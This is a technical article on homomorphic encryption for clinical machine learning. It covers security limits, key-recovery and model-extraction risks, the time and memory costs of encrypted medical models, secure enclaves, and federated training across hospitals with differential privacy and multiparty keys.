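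This arrangement protects the patient as well as before, but it exposes the company's model. A hospital that sends a layer all zeros gets back the layer's constants, and it can then work out every weight by setting one input at a time to 1. Biswas and colleagues therefore have the server shuffle its outputs into a secret order. A dishonest hospital could still recover the weights' values but not their positions, and with 512 outputs there are far too many orders to try. Biswas and colleagues know of no attack that gets around the shuffling, but they have not proved that none exists. In other systems, the two sides compute each activation jointly using another cryptographic protocol. The hospital then learns only the final answer, but the two sides have to exchange even more messages.

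### What the encryption guarantees

The standard guarantee is defined by a game in which an attacker chooses two messages, such as one record with an HIV diagnosis and one without. The hospital encrypts one at random and shows the attacker the ciphertext. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can tell which record was encrypted noticeably better than by guessing. The usual target is 128-bit security, which means the best known attack on an ordinary computer would take about 2¹²⁸ operations.

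Unlike differential privacy, whose limit holds however powerful the attacker's computer is, homomorphic encryption doesn't protect a patient's record from an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible key. Its guarantee also depends on the assumption that ring-LWE, a problem based on mathematical structures called lattices, is hard to solve. Nobody has proved this, and new results about lattices can change how long a given key stays safe. Encryption also doesn't hide from the server when the hospital sends data or how much it sends.

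### What it leaves open

Encryption protects the patient's data only until the hospital decrypts the answer. The answer can still reveal whether someone was in the training data, as it could without encryption, and it can also reveal the model. Narasimhan recovered a linear model with four inputs by sending five encrypted queries, one with every input set to zero and one for each input. The company's 16-feature model would take 17 queries if the server returned z.

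The hospital also can't tell from the ciphertext whether the server did the right calculation. The server could run a model that needs less computation, or encrypt a made-up number, and the hospital would still decrypt a plausible probability. Cryptographic proofs can show that the calculation was done correctly, but they add more computation. A simpler check is to mix in test patients whose correct results the hospital already knows. The server can't distinguish them from real patients, so this would probably catch frequent cheating but not a single altered result.

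A dishonest server can also attack the key. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, note that homomorphic encryption is not secure against an attacker who can choose ciphertexts and see them decrypted. A server has nearly that power if it can send the hospital specially made ciphertexts and watch how the hospital responds.

Anyone with the secret key can read everything encrypted under it. This matters most when several hospitals send encrypted data to a coordinator that holds the key. Narasimhan points out that even if the coordinator's software decrypts only the total, the encryption does not stop the coordinator from decrypting a single hospital's contribution. Splitting the key among the hospitals removes this risk.

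### How a shared CKKS result can expose the key

In the blood sugar example, the hospital decrypted 503. Suppose it shares the result as 5.03. The server already has the ciphertext (154,321, 80,750), so it can write

154,321 · s = 80,750 − 503 = 80,247 (mod 1,000,000)

This equation contains no unknown error, and its only solution is s = 7. If the hospital had shared 5 instead, the server would not have known the error and could not have written an exact equation. BFV and BGV remove the error before anyone sees the result, but CKKS leaves it in the last digits.

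Li and Micciancio showed that this works against real software. They attacked four widely used encryption libraries after calculations such as a variance and a sigmoid. The settings should have given more than 256 bits of security, but in most of those they tried, they recovered the key in all 100 runs. Each run took at most about a minute, mostly to create the keys and do the encrypted calculation.

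In one example, several hospitals upload records encrypted under one key, and a researcher receives a decrypted statistic. If the researcher also obtains the ciphertexts, that statistic may be enough to decrypt every hospital's records. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* explains that the weakness matters only if the key holder publishes decrypted results or shares them with someone it doesn't fully trust. A hospital that keeps the results to itself is safe from this attack, but it might expose its key if it reports exact scores to the company to help improve the model.

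The main remedy is to add random noise to the decrypted result before sharing it, which hides the original error. In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022) proved that enough Gaussian noise restores security, and that much less does not. For 128-bit security, they calculate that the noise must cover roughly the last 75 binary digits (bits) of the raw result. A somewhat weaker definition of security reduces this to about 45. Haq and colleagues scaled their numbers by only 2²⁶, so even 45 bits of noise would hide their answers. A hospital that shares results therefore needs a larger scale and modulus, which slow the calculation. The method borrows from differential privacy, but the noise protects the key, not the people in the training data.

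The noise also has to be large enough for the worst-case error. The OpenFHE library set its noise according to the average error, but an attacker who can influence the data or the calculation can make the error much larger. For example, adding 100 ciphertexts with independent errors increases the typical error tenfold, but adding the same ciphertext 100 times increases it a hundredfold. In *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, Guo, Nabokov and colleagues used this weakness to recover the key from a single shared result.

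Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing the security settings for a particular application and checking that the server runs only the calculation they were chosen for. Narasimhan reports that OpenFHE version 1.5.1 lacks this check. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) gives a verified security proof for the added noise, with a tighter bound that preserves more of the result's precision.

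Switching to an exact scheme does not fully avoid the problem. Li and Micciancio proved that exact schemes are safe from this attack if decryption is always correct, but in practice the error occasionally grows so large that decryption gives a wrong answer, which can also reveal information about the key. According to Black Alps' *The pitfalls of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), researchers soon found that all the mainstream lattice-based schemes were vulnerable.

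## The time and memory that encrypted clinical models need

Encryption makes data larger before any calculation begins. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, and the number of coefficients in each is the ring degree. With a ring degree of 16,384 and a 438-bit modulus, one ciphertext takes

2 × 16,384 × 438 bits ≈ 1.8 million bytes

The ciphertext has 8,192 slots, half the ring degree. Unencrypted, 8,192 numbers take up 65,536 bytes, so a full ciphertext is about 27 times larger than its contents. The heart disease model's 16 features take up 128 bytes, so a ciphertext that holds only those features is about 14,000 times larger than its contents.

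The 438 bits are the most that the *Homomorphic Encryption Standard*, which a group of experts adopted in 2018, allows for this ring degree at 128-bit security. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, 2025) has newer tables, and a hospital should take its limit from those. A limit a few bits lower would barely change the sizes above, but a developer who had used all 438 bits would have to give up some precision or a level.

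### Averages and linear models

The useful calculations that take the least computation use only addition. *An Agile Homomorphic Encryption and ML-KEM Scheme for Privacy-Preserving Health Data Processing* (Resende, El-Mrabet and Kühne, 2026) describes a system for a smartwatch that encrypts the time between heartbeats. The server adds up N encrypted intervals and returns the encrypted sum S. The patient's doctor decrypts S and calculates the heart rate as 60,000 × N / S, with the intervals in milliseconds. Division is awkward under encryption, so the system leaves it until after decryption. Measuring how much the intervals vary takes only one level of multiplication.

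*Hybrid Privacy-preserving Histopathological Image Classification Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Moskalewicz and Cyganek, 2026) uses a linear model to recognise types of tissue in microscope images. The hospital runs a publicly available image network on its own computer, which turns each small patch of a slide into 768 numbers. The hospital then encrypts these numbers with TFHE and sends them to a server, which applies the linear model. On a desktop processor, 100 patches took 29.85 seconds, or about 0.3 seconds each, which is more than 50,000 times as long as without encryption.

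The time fell in proportion to the number of features, and 160 features took 6.64 seconds per 100 patches. For a slide with 10,000 patches, the full model needs 50 minutes and the 160-feature model needs 11. On a large set of bowel cancer images, using the smaller model lowered accuracy only from 98.6% to 98.1%. On a small set of breast images with eight types of tumour, accuracy at one magnification fell from 85% to 77%. Moskalewicz and Cyganek measured these accuracies with software that simulates the encrypted calculation.

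They also write that the hospital cannot extract the company's model, but this is doubtful for a linear model. With Narasimhan's method, a hospital that saw the raw scores could recover the weights, at least approximately, in 769 queries.

### Chest X-rays

An image network has many layers, and when encrypted it spends most of its running time on arithmetic that an unencrypted model finishes in milliseconds. The encrypted chest X-ray network of Kim and colleagues lost little accuracy but took 76.9 seconds per film, compared with 6.23 milliseconds without encryption. To reach that time, the hospital first compressed each 256-by-256-pixel film to 4,096 numbers, which blurred some details of the lesions. Compressing to 32,768 numbers instead raised the average AUC by less than 0.01 but increased the time to almost ten minutes. Kim and colleagues report neither the processor nor the security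 level, so a hospital can't work out from their results what hardware it would need.

*Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Homomorphic Encryption*, by Machado and Idalino, reports the most complete measurements. They ran a small pneumonia network at 128-bit security on a 12-core workstation. Each X-ray took 88 seconds on average, with 56% of that time spent on convolutions (the weighted sums that scan the image) and 34% on bootstrapping. Converting the network for encryption, mainly by replacing its activations with polynomials, lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 84.9%, adding three false alarms among 234 healthy patients. The encryption itself changed none of the 624 test results.

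The films were only 28 by 28 pixels, and the network wrongly flagged almost 40% of healthy patients even before conversion. The study is therefore good evidence of the time and memory that encrypted models need, but a weak basis for judging how well they diagnose patients.

Its memory figures may matter more to a hospital than the 88 seconds. The ring degree was 65,536, and the modulus consisted of 26 primes, one for each of 25 levels and one more. The software uses 8 bytes per coefficient for each prime, so the encrypted film takes

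2 × 65,536 × 26 × 8 bytes ≈ 27.3 million bytes

for an image of about one thousand bytes. The answer comes back in 3.1 megabytes, because the calculation has used up most of the primes by then. While it works, the server needs about 30 gigabytes of memory for each film.

The evaluation keys are larger still. Each hospital has to create about 23 gigabytes of keys and send them to the server once, which takes half an hour on a 100-megabit connection. A server with 100 client hospitals would store about 2.3 terabytes. Creating one hospital's keys takes nearly 14 gigabytes of memory, which rules out small devices. After that, the hospital has little computing to do. Encrypting a film and decrypting the answer took 0.22 seconds on a laptop and 3.6 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card.

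### One encrypted step in a multiple sclerosis model

Some developers save time by encrypting only a small part of the calculation. In *Homomorphic Encryption for EDSS Classification*, Cirillo, Deufemia and colleagues estimated the disability of people with multiple sclerosis from brain scans and clinical data such as age. Their system encrypts nine clinical values and multiplies them by nine encrypted weights of the network. It then decrypts the products and uses them as the weights of an image filter. The brain scans and all other layers stay unencrypted.

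This protects very little, because each decrypted product is a weight times a clinical value. Anyone who knows the original weight, including whoever trains the network, can divide the product by it to recover the patient's value, unless the system has cut the product down to its permitted range.

Accuracy was also mixed. With one method of balancing the data, the partly encrypted model separated milder from more severe disability with 84% accuracy, against 82% for an ordinary network. With three levels of severity and the original data, it scored 52% against 64% in the results table, although the text gives 58% for the same test. Cirillo and colleagues report that encrypting even this one step made the system considerably slower, but they give no timings.

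### A DNA model that took 1.86 hours

Genetic data seems well suited to encryption because a patient can't replace a genome after a leak. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested DNAGPT, a transformer with about 100 million parameters that other researchers had trained on DNA. The task was to decide whether a sequence of 600 DNA letters contains a particular signal that marks where a gene's message ends. The model reads the sequence as 103 tokens, most of them six letters long, and passes them through 12 blocks of layers.

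A transformer is harder to run under encryption than an image network because its blocks contain square roots, divisions and exponentials. The researchers first replaced them all with polynomials so that the server could work alone. One block ran, but the keys for the whole model did not fit in their graphics processor's 80 gigabytes of memory.

They then split the work much as Biswas and colleagues had done for image networks. The server adds and multiplies ciphertexts, and the hospital's side decrypts, computes and re-encrypts whatever CKKS can't handle directly. This also avoids bootstrapping. Memory use on the graphics processor fell to less than 10 gigabytes, with another 50 gigabytes used on the main computer.

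Processing one encrypted stretch of DNA took 1.86 hours at 128-bit security on a single data-centre graphics processor of the Nvidia A100 class, introduced in 2020. The server's calculations made up 85.5% of the encrypted work, and the hospital needed only ordinary processors. The final answer matched the unencrypted model's, and the underlying score differed by about one part in 100 million.

This was one run on one input. The unencrypted model classified 91.2% of 22,604 test examples correctly. Testing the encrypted version on all of them would take that processor almost five years.

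The 1.86 hours also exclude the time needed to send data over a network. The study ran the "hospital" and the "server" as parts of one program on one machine, where they exchanged data 10,299 times. In each block, the hospital sent the server a newly encrypted ciphertext 727 times. A full-size ciphertext takes about 15 megabytes with the study's settings, so a real hospital might have to upload about 128 gigabytes for one stretch of DNA. Unless the software compressed the ciphertexts, the upload would add almost three hours on a 100-megabit connection, or 17 minutes on a gigabit one.

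Galanopoulos and colleagues say the method makes sense only if the hospital can't have the model. DNAGPT is public, so anyone with a copy can run it unencrypted, but the researchers used it to stand in for a model that a company offers only as a service. The method doesn't keep such a model secret, because the hospital sees the intermediate results of every block and could work out the weights from them by ordinary regression. It suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers for convenience or by contract, but not one that needs to keep the model secret.

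### Faster processors and better software

Much of the 1.86 hours comes from the software rather than any limit of encryption. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran BERT-Base, a language model with the same number of blocks and width as DNAGPT, on 128 tokens. This took 66 seconds on one A100 at 128-bit security, about a hundredth of the time, without the client's help. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in detail, but those differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 100.

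Memory was the main obstacle. A server has to encode a weight as a long polynomial before multiplying it by a ciphertext, and the polynomials for BERT-Base take up 1.5 terabytes. Cerium cuts this to 16.6 gigabytes by arranging the weights in repeating patterns and storing each pattern once. It also includes a compiler, which translates a description of the model into efficient processor instructions. The compiler merges thousands of tiny operations into larger ones, which engineers previously did by hand.

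The same software ran BERT-Base in 8.8 seconds on eight of Nvidia's much newer B200 processors. With Llama 3 8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, it took 43 seconds to process a 128-token prompt and produce the first token of the reply. The model's encoded weights took almost one terabyte with compression and would have taken 112 terabytes without it. Jayashankar and colleagues leave generating the rest of the reply to future work, so encrypted models of this size can't yet write a discharge summary.

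| Model and input | Hardware | Security | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Effect of encryption on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 768 features of a tissue patch | Desktop processor | Not reported | 0.3 s | Under 0.00001 s | Simulated only |
| 20-layer network, compressed chest X-ray | Not reported | Not reported | 77 s | 0.006 s | AUC from 0.880 to 0.875 |
| Small network, 28 × 28 chest X-ray | 12-core workstation | 128-bit | 88 s | Not reported | None in 624 films |
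| DNAGPT, 600 DNA letters | One A100-class processor | 128-bit | 6,683 s | Not reported | None in one example |
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Eight B200s | 128-bit | 8.8 s | 0.005 s on one B200 | None (69.3% accuracy) |
| Llama 3 8B, first token | Eight B200s | 128-bit | 43 s | 0.02 s on one B200 | No standard benchmark |

Many teams have encrypted ResNet-20, a small network that classifies everyday photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so its running times show the effect of hardware more directly. *FHEON* (2026) reports 403 seconds on a consumer processor. Machado and Idalino cite another system that took 37.6 seconds with 64 processor threads. Jayashankar and colleagues ran the network in 1.05 seconds on one A100 GPU and 0.46 seconds on one B200. Using eight B200s reduced the time only to 0.30 seconds, because the network is too small to divide efficiently among eight GPUs. Without encryption, one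 B200 takes 0.002 seconds.

Compilers also help developers who have no such hardware. Orion, one of the best known, converts an ordinary neural network into a CKKS program. Biswas and colleagues found that their own system, in which the hospital computes the activations, was up to 7.6 times faster than Orion because it avoids bootstrapping. But the hospital and server had to send each other up to 170 megabytes per image for ResNet-20 and 499 megabytes for a larger network.

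Engineers have also designed chips specifically for homomorphic encryption. Jayashankar and colleagues compared eight B200s with three such designs. The B200s were roughly as fast as the slowest design, while an eight-chip system using the fastest was on average 4.4 times as fast as the B200s. But the speeds of all three designs come from simulations, and Jayashankar and colleagues consider such chips too expensive to manufacture widely for now. If the simulations are right and BERT-Base sped up by the average amount, it would take about two seconds instead of 8.8, still far longer than the 0.005 seconds it takes without encryption. None of these designs could run Llama 3 8B, which needs more memory than they have.

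### Encrypting part of an image

If only part of an image is sensitive, the hospital could encrypt that part and send the rest openly. The server then needs encryption only for values that depend on the encrypted part, and the model's output is exactly the same as with full encryption. *Encrypt What Matters* (Backour, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time this saves on images of 224 by 224 pixels, using TFHE at 128-bit security on a laptop.

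The saving depends on how fast the hidden region spreads through the network. A convolution calculates each new value from a small window of neighbouring ones, so values just outside the region come to depend on it. For a square region m pixels wide and windows k pixels wide, the affected area after i layers has a width of

m + i(k − 1)

With 3-pixel windows, a region 32 pixels wide grows to 52 pixels after ten layers. Layers that shrink the image make the region fill a larger share of it sooner.

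Encrypting only a 32-pixel square, about 2% of the image, cut the time for a network called VGG-11 from 4,518 seconds to 251, an 18-fold speedup. Two networks that shrink the image earlier ran only 5.1 and 4.3 times faster. All three had been trained to read handwritten digits and had a small fraction of their usual channels, because the full networks would have taken too long. Backour and colleagues predict no gain for a standard vision transformer, which mixes information from the whole image from the start.

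Chest X-rays are poorly suited to this method. Someone who has an image labelled with the patient's name may recognise the ribs and heart in the visible part, and the position of the hidden square reveals to the server where the doctors saw something suspicious. The method would work better for a photograph of a rash on someone's face, if nothing in the background identifies the patient.

### Waiting time and daily output

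Latency, the wait for one answer, matters to a single patient, while throughput, the number of answers per day, matters more to a screening programme. The pneumonia network takes 88 seconds per film, so it could process about 980 films a day one after another. A server with 92 gigabytes of free memory could hold three films at once, although they would share one processor.

Packing several patients' data into one ciphertext raises throughput. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) fits up to 16 small photographs into one ciphertext. As the network shrinks the images, more slots become empty, so the system runs four groups of images through the early layers and then merges them. This keeps the ciphertexts full in the later, slower layers.

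Batching can make a patient wait much longer than the average time per image. Machado and Idalino mention a system that averages 36.9 seconds per image in batches of 227, so a whole batch takes about 2.3 hours and a patient may wait that long. All the images in one ciphertext also share a key, so a server can't fill the empty slots in one hospital's ciphertext with another hospital's images. A small clinic would have to collect images until it had a full batch, or spend computing time on empty slots.

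### What published timings leave out

Machado and Idalino followed a checklist by Yanez and Yadav, who found that most benchmarks of encrypted image networks are incomplete. The checklist covers the client's computing time, the data sent, the resources each server operation uses, the growth in data size, the energy used by small devices, the security level, and what the attacker can do. Papers on these networks usually report the server's time and the accuracy but leave out several of the other items.

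The omissions can change which system looks best. The timings by Backour and colleagues exclude key creation, encryption and decryption. Jayashankar and colleagues assume that the encoded weights and evaluation keys are already on the server, which is reasonable for a permanent service but not for a hospital's first query. The DNA study leaves out network traffic, which could more than double the total. A hospital comparing products should ask how large the keys are and how long a query takes over its own internet connection, from pressing the button to reading the answer.

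None of the studies in the table gives a price per patient. An expensive eight-processor server takes 8.8 seconds to process one encrypted text, while a single one of its processors could handle the same text unencrypted in 0.005 seconds. Counting all eight processors, the encrypted version uses about 14,000 times as much processor time.

### Why training costs far more

In all the complete encrypted models above, the server holds the weights unencrypted and only the patient's data is encrypted. Multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number takes fairly little computation. In training, the gradient depends on encrypted films, so the weights become encrypted after the first step. The server must then multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which takes more computation and requires an evaluation key each time.

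Training also has no natural end point at which the hospital decrypts. Each step starts from the previous step's weights, so the levels run out repeatedly, and the server has to bootstrap the weights as well as the intermediate results. Finally, the developer can't see whether the error is falling, so they have to either decrypt something or guess when choosing a step size or deciding when to stop.

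The pneumonia network's developers trained it, unencrypted, on 4,708 films for 30 passes, or about 141,000 readings. At 88 seconds each, the same readings under encryption would take 144 days. Computing the gradients usually takes about twice as long as the readings, so training would take about 14 months on one workstation, not counting the extra time that encrypted weights would add. Packing and graphics processors would shorten this a great deal, and training suits packing well because nobody is waiting for any one film. Even so, a hospital network that wants to protect its training data from a cloud company would usually do better to train on its own machines.

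### Secure enclaves

Hospitals can run models much faster in secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a processor. The hospital encrypts the film in the ordinary way and sends it to the server. The processor decrypts it inside the enclave, runs the unmodified model and encrypts the answer. The data stays encrypted in the rest of the machine, so the company that operates the server can't simply read it. Enclaves usually slow a model by a modest percentage, while the encrypted models in the table with a known baseline took from about 1,800 to more than 50,000 times as long as that baseline.

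To get this speed, the hospital has to trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip correctly and to guard the keys that prove a chip is genuine. It also has to trust the software inside the enclave. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring timing and memory access, or by attaching equipment to the machine. Attaching equipment requires physical access, which a cloud company has to its own machines.

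With homomorphic encryption, the confidentiality of the data depends on the mathematics and on how well the hospital guards its key. As Jayashankar and colleagues point out, it doesn't depend on the server's hardware or software. But the hospital has to trust the server to run the right model, whereas an enclave can produce a signed statement of which program it loaded. An enclave can also keep the company's model secret from the hospital.

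For most hospitals, an enclave is currently more practical than homomorphic encryption for running a full-size clinical model. Homomorphic encryption is worth the extra time and memory when the calculation is small, or when the hospital has reason to think the server's operator might attack the hardware. If the company will hand over the model, running it inside the hospital is faster than homomorphic encryption and requires less trust than either method.

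### Which clinical uses each speed allows

Encrypted calculations that take less than a second fit into almost any clinical routine. They include averages from wearable devices, counts for a disease registry, and risk scores from a linear model. A doctor could request an encrypted heart disease score during an appointment without noticing the delay.

A delay of one or two minutes is acceptable for screening X-rays overnight or for a second opinion during a consultation, the use Machado and Idalino have in mind. But researchers have so far shown this speed only on very small or heavily compressed images. A hospital would need evidence that the model still finds subtle disease at that resolution.

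Language models that answer in about ten seconds on expensive servers could sort short clinical notes or referral letters in the background. A 128-token limit is roughly 100 words of English, so longer notes would need splitting, and the model could miss connections between the parts.

Processing 600 letters of DNA takes 1.86 hours. At that rate, a gene of 60,000 letters would take almost eight days, and a whole genome of three billion letters would take about a thousand years. At the speed of BERT-Base on a single A100, the gene would take under two hours. A genetics clinic could accept that, since genetic results often take days or weeks to come back from the laboratory.

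Neural networks are still too slow on encrypted data for live uses such as surgical video. Video at 25 frames per second allows 0.04 seconds per frame, but eight Nvidia B200 GPUs take 0.30 seconds to classify one encrypted image of 32 by 32 pixels.

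## Training across hospitals with both techniques

Training a model entirely under encryption could take months. Hospitals can avoid most of that time if each one trains on its own patients' data, unencrypted, on its own machines, and encrypts only the updates it sends to the coordinating server. The server then does little more than add the encrypted updates together. *Encrypted federated learning for secure decentralized collaboration in cancer image analysis* found that updates can reveal information about the images used in training, which is why they need encryption.

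Encryption hides each hospital's update from the coordinator and the other hospitals, but it doesn't protect the decrypted total. Suppose two hospitals learn that 31 of their combined patients died within a month of a treatment. If one hospital had 30 of those deaths, it can subtract them and learn that the other had one. *A multiparty homomorphic encryption approach to confidential federated Kaplan–Meier survival analysis* (Veeraragavan, Boudko and Nygård, 2026) reports tests of this subtraction with 2 to 100 simulated sites. In each test, one site recovered the combined counts of all the others exactly. With more hospitals, the remainder covers more patients and reveals less about each, but it still has no formal privacy guarantee. The finished model also remains open to membership inference.

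Differential privacy adds noise to the total to limit what it reveals. Encryption lets the hospitals divide this noise among themselves, because they only have to protect the total. Without encryption, each hospital would need to add enough noise to protect its own update from the coordinator.

### One round with ten hospitals

1. The coordinator sends the current model to all ten hospitals.
2. Each hospital draws a random batch of its own patients, about 100, computes a gradient for each patient and clips it to length C, as in DP-SGD.
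3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds its share of the noise.
4. It encrypts the result with a public key that all the hospitals use, and sends the ciphertext to the coordinator.
5. The coordinator adds the ten ciphertexts.
6. The hospitals jointly decrypt the total, and the coordinator uses it to update the model.

Clipping each patient's gradient gives a guarantee for each patient. If a hospital instead clipped its whole update to length C, the guarantee would cover the entire hospital. Each hospital supplies about a tenth of the total, so noise large enough to hide one hospital would also hide most of what the model could learn.

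### A tenth of the noise each

Take C = 1 and a noise multiplier σ of 4. The total then needs noise with a standard deviation of 4, or a variance of 16. The variances of independent Gaussian noise add up, so each hospital can add noise with a variance of 1.6:

10 × σ²C² / 10 = σ²C² = 16

If each hospital protected its update on its own, as in Tertulino and Alencar's heart disease system, each would add noise with a variance of 16. The noise in the total would then have a variance of 160, ten times as much as needed, and a standard deviation of 12.6 instead of 4. The hospitals would need roughly three times as many patients to make up for it.

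When the ten hospitals each add a share of the noise, the noise in each update has a standard deviation of only 1.26, less than a third of what the guarantee requires. This is safe only while the updates stay encrypted, because anyone who broke the encryption would see ten updates with too little noise to meet the guarantee.

### Hospitals that drop out or collude

If a hospital drops out before sending its update, its noise is missing from the total. Colluding hospitals have the same effect, because each knows its own noise and can subtract it. If up to t of the ten hospitals might drop out or collude, each hospital should add noise with variance σ²C² / (10 − t).

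| Hospitals missing or colluding | Standard deviation left if each adds a tenth | Share of the variance each should add | Standard deviation if all ten take part honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1/10 | 100% |
| 2 | 89% | 1/8 | 112% |
| 5 | 71% | 1/5 | 141% |
| 9 | 32% | All of it | 316% |

(Percentages of the standard deviation that the guarantee requires.)

For a single release, ε rises roughly in inverse proportion to the noise, so five colluding hospitals would raise it by about 40%, and nine would more than triple it. Adding enough noise to protect against five colluding hospitals reduces accuracy moderately, but adding enough to protect against nine removes the whole advantage of sharing the noise.

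Dropouts are easier to handle than collusion because the coordinator can see which hospitals are missing. If two hospitals fail to send an update, the other eight can each encrypt and send extra noise with a fortieth of the required variance before anyone decrypts the total. The coordinator can't tell which hospitals are colluding, so the others have to allow for collusion in advance.

A dishonest hospital could also leave out its noise or send a false update, and encryption makes this harder to notice. Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues (2021), in *Truly privacy-preserving federated analytics for precision medicine with multiparty homomorphic encryption*, suggest cryptographic proofs that each input lies within an allowed range. These would catch values outside the range but not false values within it.

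### A key that nobody holds

If all the hospitals shared one secret key, any of them could intercept and read another's update. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) noted in *Web-Based Privacy-Preserving Multicenter Medical Data Analysis Tools Via Threshold Homomorphic Encryption* that nearly all homomorphic machine-learning systems of the time used a single secret key, which they considered impractical for studies across several hospitals.

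In multiparty homomorphic encryption, each hospital creates its own share of the secret key, and the full secret key is the sum of the shares. The hospitals can calculate a common public key from their shares without putting the secret key together.

In the earlier example, the encrypted sum of the two blood sugar readings was (536,921, 759,648) and the key was 7. Suppose three hospitals hold shares of that key, 2, 4 and 1. To decrypt the sum, each hospital multiplies the first part of the ciphertext by its share, wrapping around at 1,000,000. The results are 73,842, 147,684 and 536,921, which add up to 758,447. Subtracting this from 759,648 leaves 1,201, or 12.01, the same answer as with the full key.

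If a hospital sent 73,842 unchanged, anyone who knows the ciphertext could work out that the hospital's share of the key is 2. The hospital therefore adds random noise first to protect the key, as it would before sharing a CKKS result, and this slightly changes the answer.

With this arrangement, Froelicher and colleagues' system keeps a hospital's data encrypted even if all the other hospitals collude. But one hospital that goes offline can stop everyone from decrypting. The hospitals can avoid this by giving each other backup pieces of their key shares, so that any seven of the ten, for example, can decrypt. However, any seven could then also collude to read the other three hospitals' updates.

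Split keys also make long calculations faster. When a ciphertext runs out of levels, the hospitals can refresh it together instead of leaving the server to bootstrap it. Geva, Gusev and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Collaborative Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Oncological Data using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* that the joint refresh is at least a hundred times faster. With their settings, one ordinary bootstrapping operation would have taken at least 24 seconds, but a whole training step, including a joint refresh, took about five.

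The hospitals could also keep the model encrypted between rounds and decrypt only the final version. Froelicher and colleagues point out that they would then need to add noise only once, which would distort the result less. Adding noise only at the end works well for counts but rarely for deep networks, because their finished parameters usually need too much noise.

### Cheaper ways to add up

If the coordinator only needs a sum, the hospitals can hide their numbers with random masks that cancel out. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 120, 80 and 45 patients with a disease, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. A and B agree on the random number 500, A and C on 310, and B and C on 275. In each pair, the first hospital adds the number to its patient count and the second subtracts it from its own.

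- A sends 120 + 500 + 310 = 930.
- B sends 80 − 500 + 275, which wraps around to 855.
- C sends 45 − 310 − 275, which wraps around to 460.

The three numbers add up to 2,245, which wraps around to the correct total of 245. A masked update is about the same size as the original, while in the earlier example even a full CKKS ciphertext was 27 times larger than its contents. Hospitals can add their shares of the privacy noise before masking, and the noise arithmetic is the same.

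If C drops out after the others have agreed on their masks, the masks it shared with them don't cancel and the total is useless. Practical systems therefore give the other hospitals backup pieces, which enough of them can combine to rebuild the missing masks. Masking also doesn't support multiplication, so it suits ordinary federated training better than more complicated statistics.

Another method, secret sharing, splits each number into random pieces and gives them to different computers, which can multiply and divide the numbers by exchanging messages. In *Secure bioinformatics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) combine it with multiparty encryption, using encryption for the long sums and secret sharing for the few divisions. In tests on genetic scores from up to 3,202 people, the combined method's running time stayed constant as the number of people grew, while secret sharing alone took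 proportionally longer.

### Survival curves and genome-wide studies

A survival curve shows the share of patients still alive after each period. The usual estimate, called Kaplan–Meier, is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each time up to t at which someone died. Here d is the number of deaths at that time and n the number of patients still under observation just before it. Each hospital can encrypt its own values of d and n, and the server only has to add them. Whoever receives the decrypted totals does the division and multiplication.

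Froelicher and colleagues used this method to repeat a published study of cancer immunotherapy and a genome-wide study that tested more than four million genetic variants for a link with the amount of HIV in patients' blood. Geva and colleagues later added logistic regression and a way to combine different data about the same patients, such as one institution's genetic data and another's treatment records. In the version for two data owners, neither learns which of its patients appear in the other's records.

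| Study | Patients | Simulated sites | Running time | Agreement with pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Froelicher and colleagues, survival | 1,662 | Up to 96 | Under 12 s | Identical curves |
| Froelicher and colleagues, genome-wide (faster method) | 1,857 | 12 | Under 1 h | Same two genetic regions |
| Geva and colleagues, survival | Up to 1,006 | 2 | 21 to 80 s | At least 5 digits |
| Geva and colleagues, logistic regression | Up to 1,006 | 2 | 500 s | At least 6 digits |

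The genome-wide study shows why hospitals might want to combine their data in this way. Its 1,857 patients were divided among 12 sites, or only about 155 per site. When the sites analysed their patients separately and combined the summary statistics, they found many links that were probably false. The faster encrypted method found the right regions, but its p-values for the strongest links were off by a factor of about seven on average. A slower method reduced the error to a factor of about 1.4.

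Both teams simulated separate hospitals by splitting existing datasets of real patients, so they did not have to make different hospitals' records compatible. They also released their results without differential privacy. Froelicher and colleagues describe how to add the noise but leave the choice of ε to future work.

Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2021) combined differential privacy with secure summation in *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging*. Their software, PriMIA, trained a neural network to classify children's chest X-rays and added up the hospitals' updates using secret sharing rather than homomorphic encryption. The network performed about as well as models trained locally without these protections, and an attempt to reconstruct usable images from gradients failed. *Privacy-preserving medical image analysis* (2020), an earlier account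 of the software, reports that the hospitals also used secure summation to calculate the averages and standard deviations of their data.

### Deployments in real hospitals

In 2024, hospitals in Munich and Rome reported a joint analysis of 48 patients, 24 from each, who had received radiotherapy for adrenal tumours. *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation* describes how they calculated the results without pooling the records. The tumours disappeared completely in 21% of patients, or ten people. Each hospital could subtract its own cases from the ten to find how many the other had, even if the calculation itself was perfectly secure.

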